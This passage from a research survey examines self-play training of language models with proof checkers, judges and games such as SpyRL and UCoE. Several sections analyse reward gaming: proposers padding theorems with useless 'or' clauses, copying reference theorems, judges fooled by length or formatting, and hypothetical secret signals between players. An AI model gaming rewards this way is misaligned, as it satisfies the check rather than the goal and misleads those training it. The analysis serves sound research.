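| Prompting with 50 examples, no training | 6.48% | 7.24% |
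| Training without new problems | 10.99% | 10.99% |
| Full method | 25.25% | 16.18% |
| Full method, but training on unchecked programs | 11.31% | 7.75% |
| Full method, but without difficulty labels | 23.03% | 13.83% |
| Full method, but with the same examples in every prompt | 20.28% | 14.25% |

Training on new problems more than doubled the model's result on MBPP, but only when Verus checked the solutions. Without this check, the new problems barely helped on MBPP and made the model do worse on HumanEval than if it had trained without them. The difficulty labels mattered much less, and their effect on the MBPP result could be due to chance.

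This shows that checking is essential, but not that the check has to be a formal proof, because the researchers compared Verus only with no check at all. A decent set of tests might have given much of the same benefit.

When the researchers raised the number of new problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000, the MBPP result rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval result stayed at about 14%.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

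*Propose, Solve, Verify* illustrates formal verification with a sorting program and describes its postcondition as requiring a sorted result. If that were the only requirement, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Verus would correctly accept it. The specification would also need to require that the result contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

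The researchers show this example beside three ordinary unit tests, one of which requires the list 3, 2, 2, 1 to become 1, 2, 2, 3. The empty-list program would fail that test. So a few tests can catch a mistake that a sound proof misses, if the person who wrote the tests had the right task in mind.

The specification for the largest number would also be too weak if it lost either half of its postcondition. If it required only that $m$ be at least as large as every number in the list, the program could always return 2,147,483,647, the largest number its output can hold. If it required only that $m$ appear in the list, the program could return the first number.

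When an agent attempts a well-known problem, its formal statement of the problem can be compared with one that people already trust. According to Mereja, a program made this comparison for Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that experts had to make sure the Lean code stated the right problem. An agent that invents a task has no trusted statement to compare with.

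The results on MBPP and HumanEval are more reassuring, because the proposer did not write the specifications in those tests. The solver learned something useful from the proposer's specifications, whatever their flaws. But the researchers don't report how many of them were too weak, and training is wasted if the solver often practises returning empty lists, even if each proof is correct.

### Partial credit for failed proofs

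A model learns little from a strict check that it almost never passes. In *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026), the same kind of 3-billion-parameter model initially solved 0.4% of the Verus problems translated from the other verification language. With eight attempts per problem, all eight would fail about 97% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those problems.

Yang tried giving partial credit for signs of a good attempt, such as complete code blocks, the required clauses in a specification, and annotations on loops. In exploratory runs, this repeatedly worsened the final results, and the proposer's output often became less varied. Yang therefore recommends using these signs only to decide which outputs are eligible for training, and using Verus alone to determine whether the solver succeeded.

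The advantage formula shows why even a small bonus can do harm. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but two of them contain loop annotations and earn 0.1 each. The mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so each of the two has an advantage of

$$\frac{0.1-0.025}{0.043} \approx 1.7.$$

If those two attempts had succeeded and earned 1 each, their advantage would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Training would reinforce the annotations as strongly as it would reinforce two correct proofs. Yang divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation, which also cancels the size of the bonus.

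Explorer-Zero also gave partial credit, apparently with better results, but it rewarded states the solver had reached on the way to its goal, whereas a loop annotation may not bring the solver any closer to a proof. This difference could explain the conflicting results, although Yang's runs were not a controlled comparison.

Yang dealt with the shortage of successes by first training the model on verified output from earlier rounds, which raised its success rate to 26.6%. In the main stage, one model then played both roles. The proposer earned a reward of 1 when exactly one of the solver's eight attempts succeeded, and 0 otherwise. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

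$$8p(1-p)^7,$$

which peaks at 39% when $p$ is one in eight. Even a perfectly chosen problem would usually earn the proposer nothing.

ANCORA's final model solved 81.5% of the problems, compared with 65.6% for *Propose, Solve, Verify*, when both methods used those problems as starting points. With the earlier study's prompt format, ANCORA's model solved 74.3%. On MBPP, without using its problems as starting points, ANCORA's model solved 36.2%, compared with 25.25% for *Propose, Solve, Verify*, although three MBPP specifications were accidentally included in the early training data. ANCORA's results come from a single run, so they show that the combination can work well but not how much each part contributed.

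ANCORA's filter rejects postconditions that don't constrain the result. "The result is sorted" does constrain it, so this rule alone wouldn't remove the loophole in the sorting example.

### Inventing theorems as stepping stones

In Lean, the proposer can write a mathematical statement, and the solver has to prove it. The proposer doesn't need to supply a test or a model answer, because the same proof checker works for every statement.

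In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) mention two earlier systems that use this approach. Minimo (Poesia and colleagues, 2024) starts with only the axioms of a mathematical subject. STP (Dong and Ma, 2025) invents new statements based on theorems it has already proved. Bailey and colleagues' own method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts from theorems the solver has not yet managed to prove and uses invented ones as stepping stones toward proving them.

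Their targets are 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, that software had translated into Lean. Such translations sometimes produce false statements, so the researchers had a model try to prove each statement's negation. If Lean accepts a proof of the negation, the original must be false, but this test misses false statements whose negations the model did not prove. The researchers then used GPT-5 mini to discard more statements that seemed impossible to prove.

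Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, serve as the solver, the proposer and the Guide. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts to prove every target theorem. For each target that remains unproved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be simpler and help with the proof, and the solver makes eight attempts at that too. The Guide scores the quality of each invented theorem. The researchers train the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proves in at most half its attempts, so that training focuses on harder theorems.

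The proposer's reward is a product,

$$R = R_{\text{difficulty}} \times R_{\text{quality}}.$$

If $s$ is the solve rate, the difficulty term is $1-s$, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails or when the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide determines the quality term by rating three things: how relevant the theorem is to its target ($r$, from 0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is ($c$, from 0 to 4), and whether it has unnecessary assumptions ($d$, which is 1 if it does and 0 if not). The score is

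$$R_{\text{quality}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \ge 3,\\ r + (2-c) + (1-d) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A theorem that is directly useful for the target ($r=4$), has a fairly simple conclusion ($c=1$) and needs all its assumptions ($d=0$) gets a quality score of 6. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the difficulty term is 7/8 and the reward is $6 \times 7/8 = 5.25$, before the researchers rescale the rewards within each batch. If the proposer adds a string of unrelated alternatives to the conclusion, the complexity rating rises to 4 and the reward drops to 0, however difficult the theorem is. If the method added the quality and difficulty terms instead of multiplying them, a difficult but useless theorem would still receive a positive reward.

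### More theorems proved

Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimate that the method would eventually prove 7% more of the targets than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 6.3 million generations, it had proved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each.

The comparison with the larger model shows more about the value of long practice than about which model is the better prover. By that point, the small model had produced nearly 1,900 outputs per target, including its work on invented theorems. It had also trained on these targets, and a theorem counted as solved if any attempt had ever succeeded.

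The comparison with reinforcement learning alone is fairer. Reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million generations, and Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these. But Self-Guided Self-Play had 8 million generations, and any second run would probably prove some theorems that the first had missed. The fitted curves partly address this because they compare the long-run limits of the two methods, but those limits are extrapolations.

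The solver also trained on more of the theorems invented for a target as it got closer to proving that target. We would expect this if the invented theorems were good stepping stones, but also if the solver were just improving at that kind of mathematics, which would bring both the target and easier related theorems within reach.

### True, difficult and useless

Bailey and colleagues then removed the quality score and rewarded the proposer for difficulty alone. Late in training, the proposer began to write long conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as a target's. In one example, both versions of the proposer started from the same unproved theorem about the sides of a shape. The version with the quality score assumed an order for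 the side lengths, a step the original proof needs, while the version without it wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

Nothing had gone wrong with the proof checker. Lean still checked every proof, and the solver still earned rewards only for correct ones. The problem was in the statements, as a simple example shows. For every whole number $n$,

$$n^2+n \text{ is even, or } n^3=5n+1, \text{ or } 7 \text{ divides } n+3.$$

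This is true because $n^2+n = n(n+1)$, and one of two consecutive numbers is always even. The other two alternatives add nothing, but the solver has to work out which one to prove and may waste attempts on the wrong ones. A difficulty reward probably encourages the proposer to add useless alternatives because they can lower the solve rate without making the theorem impossible to prove.

The proposer can pad any theorem in this way. If $A$ has a proof, then so does "$A$ or $B$" for any statement $B$. So every useful theorem yields infinitely many useless ones that Lean correctly accepts.

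A proof checker can't show whether a statement was worth proving, because that depends on things outside the proof, such as what the solver already knows and what someone wants it to prove next. The solve rate doesn't show this either. A padded theorem and a valuable stepping stone may both have a solve rate of one in eight, in which case they earn the same difficulty reward.

Bailey and colleagues filled this gap with an ungrounded judgement, since the Guide's scores are a language model's opinion and no program checks them. But the researchers also examined theorems from a long trial run and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The final instructions explicitly mention "or" clauses. Relevance to the target would be hard to measure with a program, but a short one could have counted those clauses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement required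 a model's judgement.

The Guide doesn't need to be as accurate as a judge of proofs. If it overrates a useless theorem, the solver wastes some practice but still learns from a correct proof. A consistent bias would do more damage because it would steer the proposer away from whole kinds of theorem. For example, a bias against conclusions containing "or" would count against some important theorems, such as the theorem that a prime number that divides $ab$ must divide $a$ or $b$. The Guide's instructions allow for closely related alternatives like these, but the Guide isn't updated during training, so its ratings can't adjust when a kind of theorem it underrates becomes useful.

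The quality score affected the final result much less than it affected the invented theorems. The estimated long-run solve rate was 67.1% with the score and 65.5% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the estimate by about 1.1 points. The run with the score proved more targets throughout training, so the small benefit may well be real.

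Two other variants suggest that what the proposer sees matters more. When the researchers stopped training the proposer but still showed it the unproved targets, the solver soon learned to prove most of the proposer's theorems. This version did worse than the one without a quality score but still beat reinforcement learning alone. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty and stopped showing it the targets, it wrote many difficult theorems, but these gave no advantage over reinforcement learning alone. Showing the proposer the targets kept even the padded theorems somewhat useful.

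### Rewarding theorems for what they teach

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the model's assessment with a calculation. Training on a proof moves the model's weights in some direction. If a new theorem moves them in nearly the same direction as a reference theorem does, training on either one should help with the other.

Let $L$ be the solver's error on the reference proof and $\theta$ its weights. Let $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradients for the new proof and the reference proof, which describe how the error on each changes with the weights. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on the new proof, the error on the reference falls by approximately

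$$L(\theta) - L(\theta-\eta g) \approx \eta\, g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}.$$

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

$$\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Only theorems that the solver proves in some but not all attempts can earn it.

The researchers tested this on the same 3,323 theorems. Each new theorem started from one the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. The proposer soon learned to copy the reference, which was the best way to match it. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies of their starting points. In an earlier round that the researchers checked in detail, 77.5% were identical apart from names and spacing. As with the "or" statements, the proofs Lean accepted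 were valid.

To prevent copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by $1-J$, where $J$ measures how much text the two statements share. The share of close copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. With this change, the method proved as many targets in 93 rounds as a difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% less computing time. By round 150, however, it had proved only 21 more theorems than the difficulty reward (2,031 compared with 2,010). The researchers ran each method once, so the time saving could be smaller or larger in another run.

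*CompassPlay* also tested the reward on Absolute Zero's programming tasks, this time using as the reference 32 human-written mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Average scores were 1.5 percentage points higher on programming and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with Absolute Zero's own difficulty reward. Calculating the new reward makes each step slower, and after equal computing time the gains were only about 1.0 and 0.7 points.

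The gradient comparison is less subjective than the Guide's scores, but it measures usefulness only for the chosen reference. A theorem that started a new area of mathematics might have little in common with any proof the solver already had, and would then receive a low score. The Guide has a similar limitation because it scores relevance to a list of targets that people chose. Minimo had no such list, so neither method would determine which theorems it should pursue from the axioms alone.

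### Proofs about ordinary software

Formal proofs now cover far more ordinary software than before. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic described a much faster approach in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem, a verification company.

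The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software can call a library, would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and verified the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a bug, but a proof has to cover every input the specification allows.

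The project could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means much the same thing for all of them. Claude could adapt the existing tests without defining everything each library was supposed to do. But an image decoder that turned every picture black could also meet this specification. Proving that a decoder produces the right picture would require a specification of the right picture for every file. The proofs also apply only to the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and only to sequential programs on one type of processor in a simulated version of Linux.

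## Training on tasks that have no definite check

Self-play research mostly avoids tasks like writing a good story, which nobody can formally specify. Yu and colleagues say the field concentrates on code and mathematics because programs can easily check the work there. They also point out that a proposer can't measure difficulty without a check. For tasks like writing a moving eulogy, the proposer has no solve rate to aim for, so it may swing between trivial tasks and tasks far beyond the solver.

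### Judges with and without a rubric

A language model could judge the eulogy, but Yu and colleagues found that superficial features easily mislead such judges. They chose 150 pairs of answers: 50 in which length could sway the verdict, 50 in which formatting could, and 50 in which tone could. Each judge chose the answer it considered better, once without help and once with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer needs. A judge that guessed would be right half the time.

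| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average | Average with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 24% | 40% | 48% | 37% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 28% | 50% | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% | 46% | 48% | 50% | 84% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58% | 50% | 48% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 50% | 50% | 54% | 75% |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the worse answer in 36 of the 50 comparisons on formatting. The researchers picked these comparisons because they were misleading, so the judges would presumably do better on ordinary answers. But a model in training learns to produce whatever its judge rewards, so a judge with this weakness would soon be scoring many heavily formatted answers.

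Rubrics helped every judge. When a judge has a rubric, whoever wrote the rubric has already decided what matters. If an agent invents both the task and the rubric, the rubric can reflect the agent's misunderstandings, just as a self-written test can.

In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this by drawing on people's knowledge for the rubrics. They trained a model to write small web applications and broke each request into requirements, such as a panel that opens after a click. The reward is 0 if the application's format or source code is invalid, 0.1 if the application would fail when run, and otherwise between 0.2 and 1, depending on which requirements it breaks and how badly. Training raised the pass rate on MiniAppBench, a set of such requests, by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%.

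A program could click the button to test whether the panel opens, but in this training a language model reads the code and infers what would happen. Even a requirement with a definite answer is therefore checked without running the code.

### A writing game with a known answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, replace the question of whether a text is good with one that has a known answer. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on tasks that a rule can check. The extra S stands for "self", because the training environment creates the answer itself. Their system, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy? For summaries it works like this:

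1. A program takes a government report and secretly makes one of five players the spy.
2. The other four players, the civilians, receive the whole report. The spy's copy has a continuous 20% of the text masked.
3. All five write a summary.
4. Each player reads the summaries and votes for the one whose author seems to be the spy, or abstains.

The program chose the spy, so it can check whether each vote is correct. The model learns to vote better by earning 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one.

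The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If the spy gets $m_u$ votes, civilian $j$ gets $m_j$, and the civilians average $\bar m$, then

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_u-\bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u-\bar m)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m),$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each part. Suppose three players vote for the spy and two for civilian A. With $\beta=\lambda=1$, the spy earns −2.5, civilian A earns −0.875 and the other three civilians earn 1.125 each. These rewards always add up to zero. The training then subtracts a running average for each role, so that the model isn't blamed for the spy's harder job.

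Only the voters' reward can be verified, although Wang and colleagues call the system's rewards verifiable. They label the writers' reward "non-verifiable" in their own pseudocode, since it comes from the voters' opinions. Every vote against a civilian is a mistake and earns the voter nothing, yet such votes are the only reason one civilian earns more than another in the same game. If the voters always caught the spy, all four civilians would earn the same, however well each had written. The game can teach civilians to write better than each other only if voters tend to mistake the worst-written summaries for the spy's.

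The published settings allow such mistakes. The writers start training once the voters are right at least 90% of the time, and the voters resume training when their error rate reaches 40%.

### Do the votes track quality?

Wang and colleagues ran 100 games with summaries and 100 with stories, and asked GPT-4o to rank the five texts in each game by quality. Players with more votes had worse average ranks, but the spy could account for this relationship. If the spy always wrote the worst text and drew most of the votes, players with many votes would have an average rank near 5. The civilians' average would be 2.5, even if the voters chose among them at random. Repeating the analysis with only the civilians would show whether votes distinguish better writing from worse among players who have the same information.

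The trained models give better evidence. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred text from the trained version of Qwen3-8B to text from the untrained one. GPT-4o compared each pair in both orders, so any preference for whichever text came first should mostly cancel out. The figures are averages over five sets of summarising tasks and two sets of writing tasks.

| Training method | Summarising | Writing |
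|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Absolute Zero | 59.0% | 57.3% |
| SpyRL | 75.4% | 77.3% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash gave SpyRL similar results. On government reports, the word overlap between the summaries and reference summaries also rose from 29.0 to 34.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous responses that versions of the smaller Qwen3-4B gave to 400 writing prompts. They placed SpyRL's response above the untrained model's for 80% of the prompts in one set and 85% in the other. Each student assessed 40 prompts, so each prompt apparently got only one opinion, but none of the students was a player in the game.

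Absolute Zero and R-Zero were not designed for writing, so a fairer comparison for SpyRL is a model trained on a judge's scores. A model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores was about as good as SpyRL's, which won 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons against it on the two writing sets. The GPT-4o scores cost about $900, while SpyRL needed no outside judge. But the GPT-4o-scored model trained for only 50 rounds and SpyRL's for 100, so SpyRL's game may be more a cheap alternative to a good judge than an improvement on one.

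The grounded vote's contribution to the writing is less clear, because Wang and colleagues tested its effect only in mathematics, where players write and solve a problem based on a passage. Accuracy on one test rose from 68.2% to 79.5% with the full game, but only to 71.6% without a spy and 72.3% when the voters didn't learn. The game is also sensitive to how it is trained, since training writers and voters at the same time lowered accuracy on that test to 53.1%.

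Practice in mathematics did not improve writing either. After playing the mathematics version, Qwen3-4B won only 40.9% of writing comparisons against the same model without that training.

### Winning without writing well

A civilian tries not to look like someone who is missing information, and good writing is only one way to do that. Suppose the prompt is about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter addressed to her drowned brother. One player mentions the lighthouse, the letter and the brother in the first paragraph and then writes a dull story. Another begins twenty years later and never mentions the letter directly. The second story may be much better, but its author is easier to mistake for the spy. Voters who want to be right should suspect that player, so the training would discourage subtlety.

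Originality is risky for a similar reason. The writing game's instructions to voters suggest that civilians' stories tend to share a theme and that the spy's may drift from it. A civilian who interprets the prompt unusually could therefore attract votes as the suspected spy when the other four stories are conventional.

The players could even develop a secret signal. If every civilian opened with the last word of the hidden passage, the voters would catch the spy easily, and both the voters and the civilians would earn more. The players can't discuss such a plan, but they share weights, so training could reinforce the habit once it appeared by chance. A small penalty for drifting from the original model makes this less likely.

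The voters' instructions, by contrast, tell them to look for shallow stories, weak structure and clichés. The researchers wrote this rubric, and nothing in the game checks it. Voters earn rewards only for finding the spy, so if clichés are poor evidence of missing information, training should teach them to ignore clichés. According to the published instructions for the writing game, the spy sees no prompt at all, although the paper describes masking only 20% of it. A spy with no prompt would probably be identifiable from the subject of its story, however good the story was.

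Summarising suits the game better because a summary that covers the whole report is safer for the player and more useful to a reader. But a player could still mention one fact from every section and leave out the main finding.

Wang and colleagues don't report any of these tricks, and the students preferred SpyRL's stories for novelty and emotion as well as overall, so the tricks evidently did not dominate within 100 rounds of training. A longer run would be a harder test because the model would have more time to find them.

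### When to keep a revision

*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* leaves the model's weights alone and tries to improve its judge. The method, UCoE, starts with a draft. A checking program scores the draft on criteria such as correctness and coherence and combines the scores into a total $r$ between 0 and 1. A language model then describes how to repair the weakest criterion, and the agent revises the draft once. The revision replaces the draft only if

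$$r(\text{revision}) > r(\text{draft}) + 0.01.$$

If the scores tie or the scoring fails, the draft stays. An accepted revision may also add a short piece of general advice to the agent's memory for later tasks.

The check is a program, but it isn't fully grounded because another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scores criteria such as coherence. The program mainly does the arithmetic.

To choose between candidate programs, the researchers use the pairs of original and damaged responses mentioned earlier. The damage may be a missing passage, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. They score each program on the kind of damage it detects least reliably, then pick the program with the highest score. A program that spots 75% of omissions and 75% of unsupported claims therefore beats one that spots 95% and 55%, although the averages are equal.

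UCoE also proposes new programs as the agent works. A new program replaces the current one only if it does better on its weakest kind of damage, wins more often than it loses on a separate set of pairs, and gets no more than 5 percentage points worse on any kind of damage. In one run, correctness was the weakest criterion in 111 of the first 128 drafts. The next program multiplied the whole score by $0.4+0.6c$, where $c$ is the correctness score, so a completely incorrect answer could keep at most 40% of its score.

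These pairs have a known right answer because the researchers know which copy they damaged. But a program can learn to spot damage and still be unable to recognise an improvement. For example, it might prefer a dull story to the same story without its ending, but be unable to tell the dull story from a brilliant one.

### Who preferred the revisions?

Across six sets of open-ended tasks, UCoE's responses beat the same model's ordinary responses in 59.00% of comparisons for Qwen3-8B and 57.19% for Qwen3.8-27B, counting a tie as half a win. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B judged each pair in both orders, and no people took part in the judging.

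The agents, the model that scored the criteria and the final judge all belong to the Qwen family, so they may favour the same kinds of answer. In the 27B runs, UCoE found some of its criteria by comparing the agent's answers with those of a larger model that was also the final judge. This could have steered the agent towards the judge's style. The 8B agent used a different comparison model and gained slightly more, so this overlap can't explain its result.

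The agents also improved according to other judges, though by very different amounts. On a set of difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 compared the agents' answers with those of a fixed reference model. UCoE raised the 8B agent's win rate from 7.0% to 10.2% and the 27B agent's from 51.6% to 60.9%. On a set of writing tasks scored by a specialised critic model, UCoE raised the 8B agent's average rating only from 6.91 to 6.98 out of 10.

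The same critic helps show how well UCoE decides which revisions to keep. These are its opinions of the 8B agent's revisions on the writing tasks:

| UCoE's decision | Better than the draft | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 99 | 33 | 26 |
| Rejected | 132 | 123 | 54 |

UCoE accepted 43% of the revisions that the critic considered better and 21% of those it considered worse. That selectivity is useful, but UCoE rejected more improvements than it accepted.

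Letting the checking program evolve contributed little. On the difficult user requests, the 8B agent scored 58.3% with the full method and 56.6% when the checking program never changed. The default settings scored 57.9% elsewhere in the same study, so the 1.7-point difference could be chance. The score fell to 50.8% without the revision step, which suggests most of the benefit comes from finding one fault and fixing it.

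UCoE also adapted SpyRL's game to choose revisions without training the model. The results averaged about 45%, lower than the unrevised drafts. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, because their voters needed training before their votes were useful.

### Choosing an answer instead of writing one

Another way to get a definite answer is to turn a writing task into a multiple-choice question. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 prompts from existing datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The model receives both responses in random order and chooses one, and a program compares its choice with the dataset's label.

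Practice at choosing improved the model's own answers. The researchers compared it with ordinary training on scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict preferences. With practice at choosing, the average score over seven benchmarks was 3.29 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, 2.30 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter one, and only 0.50 points higher for a model without built-in reasoning. Nearly half of the 3.29 points came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41.

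When the model trained only on multiple-choice questions, its responses became very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model, so their method still needs an ungrounded judge for the writing. The dataset's label only records an earlier preference, so the program can check whether the model's choice matches it, but not whether the preferred response was better.

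*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses rules derived from high-quality reference texts to check a response's content and style. The trained model's responses were about as varied as those of an ordinary instruction-following model, so the references did not seem to make its writing uniform. *Writing-Zero* (2025) relies mainly on judgement, first training a model to critique and compare pieces of creative writing and then using its verdicts to train a writing model.

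### Substitutes for the original goal

Some of these methods use a related question that has a definite answer, while others are only meant to make the judge more reliable. None of them provides a definite check on the original goal of writing something good.

| Method | What it adds | What it grounds | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyRL | A vote on who had missing information | A substitute | Datasets, though players wrote their own mathematics problems |
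| Multiple choice | Agreement with a recorded preference | A substitute | Datasets |
| Reference texts | Rules based on good examples | A substitute | Prompts with reference texts |
| UCoE | A program tested on damaged responses | Only the test of the judge | Benchmarks |
| Rubrics for web applications | A list of requirements | Very little, because a model reads the code | User requests, expanded with the rubrics |
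| *Writing-Zero* | A judge trained to compare texts | Nothing | Creative-writing tasks |

Grounding the original goal would require evidence from readers, much as the sign-up experiment used evidence from simulated visitors. The students' rankings are such evidence, but Wang and colleagues used them only to evaluate the finished model.

As the last column shows, none of these agents chose its own writing goals. SpyRL comes closest to being usable by an autotelic agent. A multiple-choice question needs a recorded preference and a reference-based rule needs a reference, and a newly invented task has neither. SpyRL needs only some information that it can hide from one player. A task such as "summarise this report" provides plenty of that information, unlike "write a poem", which provides almost none.

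"Cook something a guest will enjoy" could become a version of the game if four cooks knew that the guest loves lemon and hates onions and a fifth did not. The cooks could then vote on which of them lacked this information, and a program could check the votes. But a cook who covered everything in lemon would avoid suspicion even if the guest did not enjoy the meal.

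## Does limiting agents to checkable tasks end open-ended learning?

A designer who distrusts substitutes like the cooks' vote may prefer a task filter that admits only goals with a trustworthy check. The argument that this would end open-ended learning has three premises:

1. Open-ended learning needs new kinds of goal and never stops needing them.
2. Any fixed set of checks covers only some kinds of goal.
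3. An agent trained only on the goals its checks cover stops pursuing the rest.

The argument doesn't yet show that such an agent will eventually run out of new things to learn. The goals covered by a fixed set of checks might never run out, just as the even numbers never run out although they are only some of the whole numbers. A rule that every goal must have a check also leaves people, or the agent, free to add new checks. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs a further claim, either that the goals covered by existing checks run out or that some valuable goals can't get a check when the agent needs one.

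### One proof checker, endless theorems

Mathematics is the best evidence that checkable goals don't run out. The proof assistant Lean checks a proof about prime numbers the same way it checks one about knots. An agent can even define a new mathematical object in Lean, and Lean can check proofs about it without anyone adding a new test.

Difficulty also has no computable upper limit. Suppose a program could take any statement and calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. We could then try every possible proof up to that limit and find out whether the statement has a proof. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle this for every statement. So for any formula proposed for the limit, some theorem's shortest proof will exceed it. The same is true of programming, because a task can be to write a program that prints a proof.

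An agent may not find the good theorems even if the supply is endless. It could produce new theorems forever just by adding "or" clauses to one it already has. In self-play, proposers have also stopped finding usable programs while plenty remained.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much a single check can cover. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line, which would help mathematicians understand how prime numbers are distributed (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

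The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work had taken Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. One independent checker finished checking the proof in less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

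However, people had posed the problem, and Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a proof checker can verify than of what an agent would choose to prove.

An earlier attempt gives a little more evidence about choice. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. Claude failed, but unexpectedly improved a long-standing result on how many of the zeros must lie on the critical line. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who later published the log, as saying that this work showed AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research" and not only of solving problems people give it. Moving to a nearby problem when the assigned one is out of reach is a useful skill for an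 autotelic agent, but mathematicians already knew and cared about the problem Claude moved to.

Lean can check every step of the proof even if no one can follow the argument. But Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires that an observer be able to learn from what a system produces. Techno-Science reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments in the proof, and that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. Until they succeed, people can learn from the proof that the hypothesis is true, but not much about why.

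### Value that present standards can't express

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why success may be hard to check. Sometimes the standard is clear but the evidence is slow or expensive to get. A new drug may need years of trials, but researchers know what would count as success. In other cases, the present standard can't express the value at all. The concept of entropy became valuable through theories, experiments and technologies that came later. A test based only on the problems people could already state would have missed much of its value.

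Slow evidence makes learning less efficient but doesn't put a goal permanently out of reach. Value that can't yet be expressed is a bigger problem for a designer who wants a check in advance, and it is the best support for the argument.

Cao and Yang also define when a new concept is worth having. Let $F$ be a family of tasks, and let $L(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that the agent can find with a limited amount of searching, or infinity if it finds none. Adding a concept $\pi$, whose own description has length $L(\pi)$, changes these lengths to $L'(f)$. The concept is "generative" if

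$$L(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L'(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L(f)$$

and if at least one task that had no solution within the search limit now has one.

The inequality requires a concept to shorten solutions enough to make up for the length of its own definition. Suppose a concept takes 200 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 50 symbols to 30. It satisfies the inequality over 100 tasks, because the total length, including the definition, falls from 5,000 symbols to 3,200, but not over five tasks, where the total rises from 250 to 350.

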